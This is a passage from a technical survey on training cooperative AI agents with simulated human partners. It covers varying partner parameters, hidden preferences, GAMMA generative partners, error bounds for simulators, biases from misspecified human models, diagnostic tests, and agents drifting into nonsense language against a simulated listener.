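5. **If several candidates remain, train an agent with each.** Test every agent with all the simulated partners and with a human proxy, and prefer the partner whose agent does well with the others. A lower cross-entropy is not enough to decide between them.
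6. **Record the first real users and update the partner.** Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent and refitting the human model to them. If the agent never tries a useful action, arrange some sessions in which it does, because otherwise the new recordings will lack people's response to it too.

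## Varying the model's parameters to cover differences between people

A simulated partner with one set of parameters represents only one person, so it can't cover both the literal and the pragmatic listeners in the reference games. Developers who give the partner different parameters in each game have to decide which ones to vary, by how much, and how often each kind of person should appear.

### Drawing a different person for each game

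The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose parameters that differ between people and affect what the agent should do. If the agent's best response is the same for every value of a parameter, fix that parameter.
2. Set a range for each one, either from published measurements, as Simmons and colleagues did for their pilots' delays and perception, or by fitting the model to individuals, as in the rescue task.
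3. Keep traits together if they occur together in people.
4. Train the agent on the whole mixture with the usual training loop, drawing one person per episode.

Individual fits tend to exaggerate how much people differ, because each fitted value includes some estimation error. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the fitted values and 0.3 for the errors, it is √(0.25 − 0.09), or 0.4, for the true values. A developer who uses the raw fits will train the agent with too many extreme simulated partners.

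Correlations between traits affect how often they occur together. Suppose 30% of people react slowly, 30% have poor eyesight, and the agent should leave extra room if more than 20% of its partners have both limits. If the program draws the two traits independently, only 9% of simulated partners have both, so the agent learns not to leave extra room. If the real people who react slowly are the same ones who have poor eyesight, the true figure is 30%, and the agent leaves too little room.

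### The cost of preparing for everyone

A wider range of partners is not always better. Suppose an agent can either wait for its partner to finish a job, which earns 10 if the partner is skilled and 0 otherwise, or act alone and earn 6. If a share *p* of partners are skilled, waiting earns 10*p* on average, so the agent should wait only if *p* is above 0.6.

If 80% of real partners are skilled, the agent should wait and will earn 8. A cautious developer might make half of the simulated partners unskilled. The agent then learns to act alone and earns only 6 with real people. It behaves wrongly because the mixture is wrong, even if each simulated partner perfectly copies a real person. Taking the range of parameters from measurements doesn't solve this, because drawing evenly from the range assumes that every value in it is equally common.

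The agent depends less on the mixture if it can learn about its partner first. Suppose it can watch the partner attempt a small task without reducing its own reward. Skilled partners succeed 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%. If half of partners are skilled, an agent that waits after a success and acts alone after a failure earns 7 on average, compared with 6 if it can't watch. This policy is best, by Bayes' rule, whenever the skilled share is between 27% and 86%, so the developer needs only a rough estimate of the mixture.

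A simpler agent can outscore agents that prepare for many kinds of partner. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) compared two such agents with a plain best response to a set of simulated partners. The best response scored higher than both in an Overcooked kitchen where the cooks had to keep to precise roles. The paper suggests that adapting to poor or uncooperative partners may be a disadvantage in that kitchen.

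If a developer can measure the person who will use the agent, Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest setting the model's parameters to match that person. This avoids the drawbacks of training across a wide range of parameter values, but the agent needs new training for each user.

### Random errors and stable habits

Varying β changes how often simulated people make mistakes, but under Boltzmann rationality each mistake is independent of the last, whereas real people often repeat their mistakes. If people take the longer of two routes to work 20% of the time overall and their errors are independent, someone who has taken the longer route four days in a row still has a 20% chance of taking it on the fifth.

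Now suppose that a fifth of people prefer the longer route and take it 90% of the time, while everyone else takes it 2.5% of the time. The overall rate is still 20%. But once someone has taken the longer route, the probability that they take it the next time is 0.81, and after they have taken it four days in a row, it is 0.90. Training only with partners whose errors are independent does not teach an agent to use what its partner did the day before.

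Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, represent habits by applying the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of single actions. In the notation used for the kitchen, the probability of a person having policy μ is

$$p(\mu)\propto p_0(\mu)\,\exp\left(\beta\,J(\mu,\mu)\right),$$

where *J*(μ, μ) is the expected score when both cooks follow μ, and *p*₀ is the weight each policy has before the reward counts. Laidlaw and Dragan chose a *p*₀ that favours policies which nearly always take the same action in the same situation. A person drawn from this distribution may have an inefficient habit, but keeps it throughout the game.

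There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network whose inputs are the situation and a vector *z* of 1,000 random numbers. Each *z* produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and for variety among them. This method needs no recordings of people, but the developer has to know what people are trying to achieve. Laidlaw and Dragan also trained a second network on 50,000 simulated players to predict a particular person's later actions from their earlier ones.

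In three Overcooked kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted recorded human actions no better than random guessing, while the new model did nearly as well as a behaviour-cloned model. In most of the recorded actions, people stood still, and part of the new model's success came from predicting this. With those actions removed, the new model still beat Boltzmann rationality, but it predicted the exact action slightly less often than the behaviour-cloned model did.

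Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from each model and tested the agents with a human proxy. In all three kitchens, agents whose training partners had stable habits did better than those whose partners made independent errors. An agent needs a memory of its partner's actions to adapt to a habit, but adding one made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. The experiment supports using habits to simulate realistic partners, but it doesn't show that the agents learned to recognise those habits, and no people played with the agents.

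### Partners with hidden preferences

People may also pursue something other than the official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup because the tomatoes are far away. All the partners produced by Fictitious Co-Play cooked onions. The agent trained with them put onions into a pot that a partner was filling with tomatoes, which ruined the soup.

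Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each partner a private reward:

$$R_w=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where φ*ᵢ* records whether event *i* has just happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the program draws each weight *wᵢ* at random. The partner learns to maximise this private reward while playing with another program that maximises the official score. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so Yu and colleagues kept only partners that caused clearly different numbers of events. The final pool had 36 partners, half with hidden preferences and half who wanted the official score.

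The agent scored 277.9 with a scripted partner that put only tomatoes in the pot, while three agents trained without hidden preferences scored between 15.6 and 23.3. The agent gained little or nothing with behaviour-cloned partners in onion-only kitchens.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. In the two simplest, all the agents scored about the same. In a kitchen with several orders and three pots, the new agent averaged 382.5 and the others between 316.8 and 323.5. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that added a tomato to a pot its partner had started filling with tomatoes. It also scored about as well as the others with people who preferred onions, so preparing it for partners who preferred tomatoes barely lowered its score there.

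The wider pool made training harder. With only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, learning became unstable and failed in three kitchens, so Yu and colleagues used 300. Keeping duplicate partners in the pool also lowered scores in two of the three kitchens where they tested this.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy, some hidden reward makes that policy a best response. This is a weak guarantee, because a reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good and so satisfies the theorem without explaining anyone's behaviour. Whether the pool of simulated partners covers real people depends on the list of events used to define the rewards, which the developer writes by hand. The theorem also doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent.

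### GAMMA: learning the range of partners from data

A developer who can't list people's traits or preferences can let a model find them in recordings. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this with their GAMMA method. It represents each partner by a latent variable *z*, 16 numbers that the model infers because nobody can observe them directly.

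The model has two parts. An encoder reads a recording τ of someone's play and estimates their *z*. A decoder takes *z* and the play so far and predicts the person's next action *b*. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\log p(b_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and without it *z* would carry no information about the player. The second, with weight κ, keeps the encoder's estimates close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution usually decodes into a competent player. Otherwise, the regions between recorded players could decode into nonsense.

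The program trains the agent by reinforcement learning, drawing a new *z* for each episode and using the decoder as the partner. A *z* between those of two recorded players can produce a partner that mixes their styles, so a few dozen players yield an unlimited number of partners.

Liang and colleagues trained these models on 100,000 games between simulated players. They could then adjust a model with just 20 to 50 human recordings. They encoded the recordings, averaged the resulting values to get *z̄*, and drew training partners from a normal distribution centred on *z̄* instead of zero. They also fine-tuned the decoder on the recordings.

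This shifts the range of simulated partners towards people but doesn't narrow it, and an average can mislead if people fall into separate groups. Suppose *z* is a single number, and half of people are at −2 and half at 2. The centre is then 0, so 38% of simulated partners fall within 0.5 of 0, where there are no people, and only 12% fall within 0.5 of either group.

Adding GAMMA to a set of simulated partners raised the agent's score with a human proxy or kept it about the same in all six kitchens, and helped most in the complicated ones. Liang and colleagues then tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online. They played one-minute games in two of the hardest kitchens, the second of which allowed both onion and tomato soup. The table gives the average scores.

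| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit: original | Counter Circuit: with GAMMA | Onion and tomato: original | Onion and tomato: with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi, which favours partners that clash with one another | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy Population, which rewards varied behaviour | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
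| Human recordings only | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum Entropy Population and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA clearly improved on five of the six original sets of simulated partners. The exception was the Maximum Entropy Population in Counter Circuit, where the difference could be due to chance. With human recordings alone, GAMMA helped in one kitchen but not the other, probably because there were too few recordings to learn from them how a whole range of people play.

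The version that combined simulated and human data had the highest average score in both kitchens. The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the best competing method, but the scores in its table give 20% and 9%, and the 9% lead isn't statistically significant. So an ordinary clone trained on a few dozen human games may have been just as good a training partner in the onion-and-tomato kitchen.

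GAMMA also can't produce a strategy that is missing from its data. CoMeDi's partners never cooked tomato soup, because mixing onion and tomato players in one kitchen ruins dishes. The model trained on their games didn't learn to cook it either, and the agent trained with that model scored only 34.7.

Results from other groups are mixed. *CooT* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that GAMMA averaged only 9.6 points in its first episode in Counter Circuit. The test conditions differed from those in the human trial, so the scores aren't comparable, but they suggest that GAMMA's performance depends on the test setup.

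*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps GAMMA's decoder but replaces the random draws of *z* with a second program, which searches for partners that score well with a copy of themselves and badly with the agent. If a partner scores 100 with its copy and 60 with the agent, the difference is 40, so the agent gets more practice with it. A partner that scores 0 with both has a difference of 0, so the search drops it. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their agent did better with real people than five others, including GAMMA's.

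This search changes the mix of partners, which can cause problems in the waiting game. Suppose a skilled pair earns 10, an unskilled pair earns 0, and an agent acting alone earns 6. Acting alone falls 4 short of the skilled pair but beats the unskilled pair, so the search keeps producing skilled partners. The agent then learns to always wait, which is a mistake if only half of real partners are skilled.

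### Latent variables and named parameters

Each of GAMMA's 16 numbers can affect many aspects of behaviour at once, so a developer can't look up the human range of any of them or test what would happen if a person were more forgetful. A cognitive model's parameters, by contrast, have specific meanings, such as how quickly a person forgets. *More Than Irrational* (2025) varied this rate in simulated users finding their way through a task. Its assistant inferred each user's rate, then left those with good memories alone, gave moderately forgetful users timely reminders, and told the most forgetful ones more directly what to do.

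Because the parameter has a meaning, the developer can check whether this policy is sensible and can set its range by measuring real users' memories. However, the assistant interacted only with simulated users, who all differed in a way the developers had chosen. A latent variable can capture a habit nobody thought to name, but only if the habit appears in the data. A developer with some recordings can combine the two approaches by varying named parameters where measurements exist and learning a small latent variable for the remaining differences.

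### Checking coverage with people held back

To check whether the range is wide enough, the developer should hold back all the data from some people, since testing on new actions by someone already in the training data would be too easy. The developer can then fit the model's parameters to the first half of each held-back person's games and use them to predict the second half. If these predictions are no better than those made with the average person's parameters, the model isn't capturing what makes that person different. If the best-fitting values fall outside the range or at its edge, the range is probably too narrow.

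Unusual people are the most informative. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) compared individual and population fits for five people searching computer menus, three of whom were chosen because their times were far from the average. Even if all of 20 randomly chosen people fall within the model's range, up to 14% of the population could be outside it, at 95% confidence.

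The agent's results also need checking person by person. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with three people and 10% with a fourth averages 70%, the same as an agent that succeeds 70% of the time with all four. *NestRL* (2026) reports the standard deviation across partners divided by the mean, which would be 0.49 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

A higher score after widening the range doesn't prove that the new partners resemble people. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they reach situations they never saw in training. Any varied set of partners exposes the agent to more situations, even if the partners don't vary the way people do. So does varying the kitchen. In a trial with 73 people, the agent that Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained across many kitchens scored highest of six, although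 four of the others had trained in the two test kitchens and it had not. Its partners differed only in their random seeds and how long they had trained. To separate the effect of more humanlike partners from the effect of more situations, a developer can train a second agent with one partner and start its games from the situations that the varied partners reach.

Even a wide range of parameters leaves gaps if every partner has the same structure. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) limits its claim of adaptation to new partners "in a similar strategy space". The partners that cooked only onions differed in skill and convention, but no setting would have made one of them prefer tomatoes. A model that draws a person's traits once per game and then keeps them fixed also can't represent someone who is still learning. In the GAMMA trial, people's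 scores rose as they played more games. Test partners drawn from the same model would have both gaps, so the agent also needs to be tested with a partner whose model has a different structure.

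## Finding how errors in the simulator bias the trained agent

No simulated partner matches people exactly, and many of the differences do no harm. An error matters when it changes which policy is best, because the agent then learns the wrong policy, and longer training doesn't help.

In the earlier example, an agent must get its listener to pick the hatless face. It can say "glasses", or it can give a full description, which always works but reduces its reward by 0.2. With a simulated pragmatic listener whose α is 4, "glasses" earns 0.94 and the full description earns 0.80, so the agent learns to say "glasses". If it is then paired with a person who interprets words literally, it earns 0.50, when the full description would have earned 0.80.

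The transfer gap here is 0.94 − 0.50, or 0.44. Of this, 0.14 arises because literal listeners are harder to talk to, and no agent could earn more than 0.80 with them. The other 0.30 comes from the agent's own choice. This is its regret, the difference between what the best policy would earn with the same person and what the agent earns.

### Wrong parameters, wrong mix and wrong structure

The same agent can go wrong because of three different errors in the simulator.

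| Real listeners | Error in the simulator | "Glasses" earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic, α = 4 | None | 0.94 | 0 |
| Pragmatic, α = 1 | Wrong parameter | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Half pragmatic with α = 4, half literal | Wrong population mix | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| All literal | Wrong structure | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The sizes depend on the numbers in this example. Each error needs a different repair. Refitting α corrects a wrong parameter, and testing a sample of listeners corrects a wrong mix. Refitting α can't correct misspecification, because no value of α turns the pragmatic listener into a literal one. Even with α = 0, when the pragmatic listener assumes that speakers pick any true word at random, it chooses the hatless face 67% of the time.

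Refitting can still help when the structure is wrong. A developer who fits α to literal listeners will get 0 and predict a success rate of 0.67, which is too high. But 0.67 is still below 0.80, so the agent correctly learns to give the full description.

A correct parameter can also become wrong during use. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that starts with an accurate estimate of how a person weighs information, but the estimate goes out of date as the person learns.

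### How much a small error can cost

Suppose that in every situation, the probabilities that the simulated partner and the person give to any set of actions differ by at most a small amount ε. The game lasts *T* steps, with a reward between 0 and *R*max at each step. How far apart can the agent's scores with the two partners be?

Imagine two copies of the game, one with the simulated partner μ and one with the person *h*. The same random numbers drive both, arranged so that the partners choose the same action as often as possible. At each step they then differ with probability at most ε. If they first differ at step *t*, the games may have nothing in common from then on, which affects at most *T* − *t* + 1 rewards. Adding up the steps gives

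$$\left|J(\pi,\mu)-J(\pi,h)\right|\ \le\ \varepsilon R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\ =\ \varepsilon R_{\max}\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Call the right-hand side *B*. The simulator can make the best policy for the person look worse by up to *B*, and make the policy the agent learns look better by up to *B*. The learned policy π̂ scores at least as well in simulation as the truly best policy π\*, so

$$J(\pi^{*},h)-J(\hat\pi,h)\ \le\ \left[J(\pi^{*},h)-J(\pi^{*},\mu)\right]+\left[J(\hat\pi,\mu)-J(\hat\pi,h)\right]\ \le\ 2B.$$

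With ε = 0.05, *T* = 20 and rewards of at most 1, *B* is 10.5 and the regret is at most 21. The whole game is worth at most 20 points, so the bound provides no information. It is informative only if ε is below 1/(*T* + 1). For the 300 steps in a minute of Overcooked, this means the simulated partner would have to be within 0.33 percentage points of the person in every situation.

Part of the problem is that the sum counts some errors twice, since a game that has already gone off course can't go off course again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected for this. In the example, the probability that the two games still match after *t* steps is at least 0.95*ᵗ*, so the scores differ by at most

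$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(1-0.95^{t}\right)\approx 7.8.$$

The regret is then at most 15.6 out of 20, which is informative but hardly reassuring.

Lobel and Parr also proved that their bound on the score difference can't be improved without further assumptions. Their worst case is a task that gives 1 point at every step until something goes wrong and nothing afterwards. In most kitchens, a mistake does less damage. If each wrong move loses only that step's reward, an ε of 0.05 changes the score by at most 1 point over 20 steps, and the regret is at most 2. A developer can therefore learn more from checking whether the pair can recover from an unexpected action than from a small improvement in the partner's average accuracy.

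Recent work gives versions of the bound for other settings. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) covers tasks with a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end, where simulation errors can change the expected reward by at most *T*ε, and never by more than 1. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) covers games with hidden information and averages the prediction errors over the course of real play, so errors in situations that never arise don't affect the bound. But the situations that arise depend on the agent's policy, so a simulated partner that is accurate enough for one agent may not be accurate enough for another.

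### Partners who are too rational or too noisy

The bounds limit how much damage simulator errors can do, but they don't show which way the errors bias the trained agent. Much of the evidence about the direction of this bias comes from reward inference, in which a program uses a person's actions to infer what they want.

An agent trained with an overly rational partner learns to depend on help that people won't give, or won't give in time. In the Minecraft study, agents trained with the two fastest and most efficient builders did worst when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them with all eight simulated people. Those two builders also lacked human habits, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rationality.

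Reward inference provides a cleaner comparison. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly chooses an option worth 2 points less than the best one. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−2β). This limit is 0.37 if the program assumes β is 0.5, but only 0.018 if it assumes β is 2, which is so low that one mistake can nearly rule out the true reward. When the person makes no mistakes, the true reward fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the program assumes. A low β then only makes the inference less certain.

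*I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves a similar result about what people are able to do. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates people's abilities infers the wrong preference, while one that underestimates them can't infer any preference. Suppose someone takes a plastic cup because they can't reach the glasses. A robot that assumes they could reach the glasses will infer that they prefer plastic. If a robot wrongly assumes that someone could reach only the plastic cups, it learns nothing about their preference.

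The lesson from reward inference, to err toward slightly too much noise, doesn't fully carry over to partner training, because a noisy partner can teach the agent to stop cooperating. Cui and colleagues suggested that this happened in Hanabi, where an agent trained mostly with weak partners gave fewer hints. In the waiting game, an agent that underestimated its partners did all the work alone and earned 6 instead of 8. But the lunar lander agent trained with slow, imprecise partners did about as well with competent partners as the strongest alternatives did. How much excess noise hurts the agent seems to depend on how much the task rewards relying on the partner, though none of these studies tested that directly.

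### Partners who are too compliant

The evidence about compliance is less direct. The hallway calculation suggests that an agent will learn to insist if its simulated partners give way too readily, but that is an inference from a model of how people adapt.

Swamy and colleagues used an extreme form of this assumption, in which the simulated driver knows the agent's plan before the agent moves. A real driver can react only after seeing the agent's car move. If that driver is closing the gap at 10 metres a second and takes half a second to react, the gap will be 5 metres shorter than the agent expected. An agent trained with the simulated driver would probably leave too little room, but Swamy and colleagues did not test this with people.

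Advice raises the same problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) expresses the benefit of an AI system's advice as the gain from using it perfectly minus a penalty for using it badly. If perfect use would gain people 10 points and the penalty is 15, the advice leaves them 5 points worse off. A simulated user who always makes the best use of advice would hide the penalty. The result is mathematical and doesn't establish how large the penalty is for real users.

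People who ignore an agent's advice can also lead it into situations that didn't occur in its training. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an agent trained without a person in the loop. The software that participants used differed from the training environment, so they sometimes had to override the agent to get the best outcome. The paper leaves for future work the question of how such an agent behaves when people don't follow its suggestions.

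### Partners who are too informative

A person can act only to get something done, or choose actions that also show the agent what they want. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of person literal and the second pedagogic. They ask which kind is safer for an agent to assume when it doesn't know which it is working with.

In their example, an agent watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the agent starts out considering both rules equally likely and sees the person use the pavement. An agent that assumes the person is literal becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain. If the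 grass was allowed and a literal person just happened to choose the pavement, the second agent is wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan proved a ranking that holds in every shared-reward game. Write *h*₀ and *h*₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and π₀ and π₁ for the agent's best response to each. The expected scores of the four pairs are then in this order:

$$J(\pi_1,h_1)\ \ge\ J(\pi_0,h_1)\ \ge\ J(\pi_0,h_0)\ \ge\ J(\pi_1,h_0).$$

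The outer two inequalities hold because each agent is a best response to its own kind of person. The middle one holds by assumption, because a pedagogic person is defined as doing at least as well with the literal agent as a literal person would. A pedagogic agent paired with a literal person therefore never does better than a literal agent paired with a pedagogic person.

The choice between "glasses" and a full description fits this ranking, with the pragmatic listener in the pedagogic role and scores of 0.94, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50. The literal assumption also loses less when it is wrong here: 0.14 with a pragmatic person, compared with 0.30 for the pragmatic assumption with a literal one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If the penalty for the full description is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the scores become 0.94, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. The ranking still holds, but the literal assumption now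 loses 0.34 when it is wrong and the pragmatic assumption only 0.10. The theorem compares the scores of mismatched pairs, so a developer who wants to limit regret has to calculate it for the task.

Milli and Dragan then tested the assumptions on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid, across tiles of three colours, towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible rules for an agent to tell apart. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others also earned the points of a learner who they knew would watch them.

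As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic agent did worse with literal people than the literal agent did with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the literal agent did better than the pedagogic agent even when people were trying to teach, though its lead was small enough to be due to chance. In simulation, the pedagogic agent had been clearly better with pedagogic people.

A simulator can bias the agent by assuming the wrong mix of people. The pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, and the literal model better described the rest. When the researchers simulated this mix, the pedagogic agent's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. Differences between individuals mattered more than the average. The pedagogic agent was right 97% of the time when everyone chose half their actions pedagogically and half literally, but only 90% of the time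 when the mixture was fitted separately for each person.

The mix doesn't explain everything, because a pedagogic agent with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. A mixture of the two models predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the agent did not improve its inferences.

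They also constructed a case in which the model that predicts actions better is worse for inferring goals. The less accurate model works better because its error offsets the agent's mistaken assumption that two goals are equally common, when one occurs twice as often in the data. Swamy and colleagues found a similar coincidence with their aggressive driver. Correcting one error in a simulator can therefore make the agent worse until the developer also corrects the error it offset.

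### Why reward inference is a different problem

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate a human model must be for a program to infer the right reward. They first showed that if actions can vary continuously, then for any model and any set of recordings, there is a possible person who behaves almost identically to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value.

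The proof works by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, which real people are unlikely to do. The second theorem rules out such cases by requiring that probabilities change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as the reward changes, further change in the same direction can't make it attractive again. Under this condition,

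$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert^{2}\right]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(h(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

Here θ\* contains the numbers that define the true reward, θ̃ is the program's estimate of them, and *c* measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds. The average on the right is over the situations the person visits. To halve the bound on the distance between the two rewards, the developer has to cut the model's divergence from the person to a quarter of its value.

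Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence that particular biases cause, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose there are five actions, rewards are at most 1, and the person discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 per step while the model assumes 0.9. The bound is then 50, even though a model that gave every action the same probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6 from any person.

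Their experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, who misjudged how their actions would turn out, or who were still learning, and the inferred reward generally became more accurate as the human model did. They also cloned a policy from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this clone into a near-optimal model, the inferred reward steadily approached the true reward. The clone stood in for the real people throughout, so the test doesn't include errors in the clone.

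These results apply only partly to partner training. In reward inference, the program uses the human model to interpret a fixed record of what a person did. In partner training, the developer usually knows the reward, and the model generates behaviour that the agent can influence and exploit. The agent can therefore seek out situations where the model is wrong.

The measures of success also differ. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward rather than the performance of an agent that uses it, because in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss. The two problems overlap when an agent must infer its partner's goal during the task, as the household helpers do. Such an agent can both misinterpret its partner's behavior and wrongly predict what the partner will do next.

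### Three diagnostic tests

To find out whether the choice of partner matters, the developer can train an agent with each candidate model and test every agent with all of them. The developer should compare agents that play with the same partner, because some partners are harder for every agent. In the "glasses" example, the agent trained with the pragmatic listener scores 0.94 with that listener and 0.50 with the literal one, while the agent trained with the literal listener scores 0.80 with both. The first agent is therefore 0.30 behind when playing with the literal listener, and the second is 0.14 behind when playing with the pragmatic one.

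This test can't find an error that all the models share. In the rescue task, the level-2 agent had an advantage in teams of programs, but the advantage disappeared with people. The test also needs a task in which a wrong model leads to a wrong plan. Swamy and colleagues abandoned an earlier version of their driving task, in which the agent tried to make another driver move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions also had the driver moving away, so even bad models produced the right plan.

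Changing one parameter at a time shows which measurements are worth making. The developer first tests the existing agent at each new value, then trains another agent at that value and compares the two. The comparison is needed because a lower score may only mean that the partner has become harder to work with. When α falls from 4 to 1, the agent that says "glasses" earns 0.19 less, but a retrained agent would recover only 0.05 of this. The best choice changes when α is about 1.6, so if measurements show that α is above 2 for nearly everyone, a more precise estimate won't improve the agent.

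Recording how much the partner's behaviour changes is also useful. In one of the grids that Hong and colleagues used, a small change in the person's beliefs altered their actions much more than in the other grids, and the inferred reward was correspondingly less accurate. The change in behaviour predicted this loss of accuracy better than the change in the parameter did. Varying one parameter at a time misses errors that cancel or reinforce each other, so the developer should also vary the most influential parameters together.

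The last test checks how the simulated partner behaves in situations that people rarely reach. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that an agent learns to repeat. For example, a simulated cook might always step aside when the agent blocks a doorway. If nobody blocked a doorway in the recordings, the model's accuracy score won't reveal the problem. The developer can list the situations in which the trained agent spends much more time than people did, starting with those just before the agent earns a large reward, and then watch what the partner does in them.

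A program can do part of this search. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy that best exposes a simulator's errors is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. Their experiments used physical control tasks, where a program can check the simulator against the true environment. When the simulator stands in for a human partner, every check needs a person. A version that would need fewer human checks, which they did not test, would reward the policy for reaching situations where a cognitive model and a clone disagree, and then show people only those situations.

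### Remedies and what they cost

If a parameter is wrong, a short calibration session may be enough to correct it. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal and estimated their error rate from their departures from the best choice. They used four goals and collected five responses to each. In simulation, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. Fitting β also helped with real people, even though their errors didn't follow the Boltzmann rule. Calibration takes a few minutes of each user's time, and the estimate may not hold for a harder task or a more experienced user.

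A simulator with the wrong structure needs a different model, but the new model can be approximate. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming Boltzmann errors when people had other biases could make reward inference worse than not attempting it, while assuming the right type of bias led to much better inference, even with only an approximate model of that bias. A developer with limited time should therefore identify which bias people have, such as impatience or forgetfulness, before measuring its exact strength.

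When several models remain plausible, the developer can train the agent to maximize its worst-case score. In the "glasses" example, this agent gives the full description, which guarantees 0.80 but scores 0.14 below the best option with every pragmatic listener. If the penalty for the description were 0.4, the description would still have the better worst-case score (0.60 against 0.50), but "glasses" would have the smaller worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best possible score with each model. Minimizing this regret is usually less cautious, but the developer needs to know the best score with each model, which requires training a separate agent for each.

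Another approach penalises the agent for straying from the recorded data. This keeps the agent away from situations where the partner is unreliable, but it also stops the agent from trying anything new, such as merging in front of the driver in the study by Swamy and colleagues. Chaudhary and colleagues search for difficult partners, which allows more exploration, and their generative model keeps out absurd ones. Like GAMMA, though, this method can't produce habits missing from its data.

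The agent can also work out during the task what kind of partner it has. This takes time and helps only if the agent acts on what it has learned. In kitchen games, *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) measures a "belief-action gap", which is how often an agent with a correct estimate of its partner's skill still continues an outdated plan or duplicates the partner's work. If this happens often, a more accurate partner model won't help until the agent learns when to change its plan.

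New recordings of people with the trained agent can reveal all three kinds of error, because they cover the situations the agent creates. They are also the most expensive remedy, and Swamy and colleagues warn that an agent that performs badly at first may put users off or endanger them. The diagnostic tests can reduce the cost by showing which situations to record. If the agent has learned to block doorways, for example, a session in which people respond to a blocked doorway is more useful than another hour of ordinary cooking.

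## Training against a simulated listener without losing ordinary language

An agent that learns to speak to a simulated listener earns reward when the listener picks the right object, whether or not the message is English. Suppose the agent has to point out a red circle among three shapes, and the listener is a neural network trained on ordinary descriptions. The network picks the right shape with probability 0.95 when it reads "red circle", and with probability 0.99 when it reads "lamp lamp seven". The loss given earlier for speaking agents is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.051 for the ordinary phrase and 0.010 for the nonsense. Training therefore favours the nonsense, even though a person reading it could only guess which shape the agent meant.

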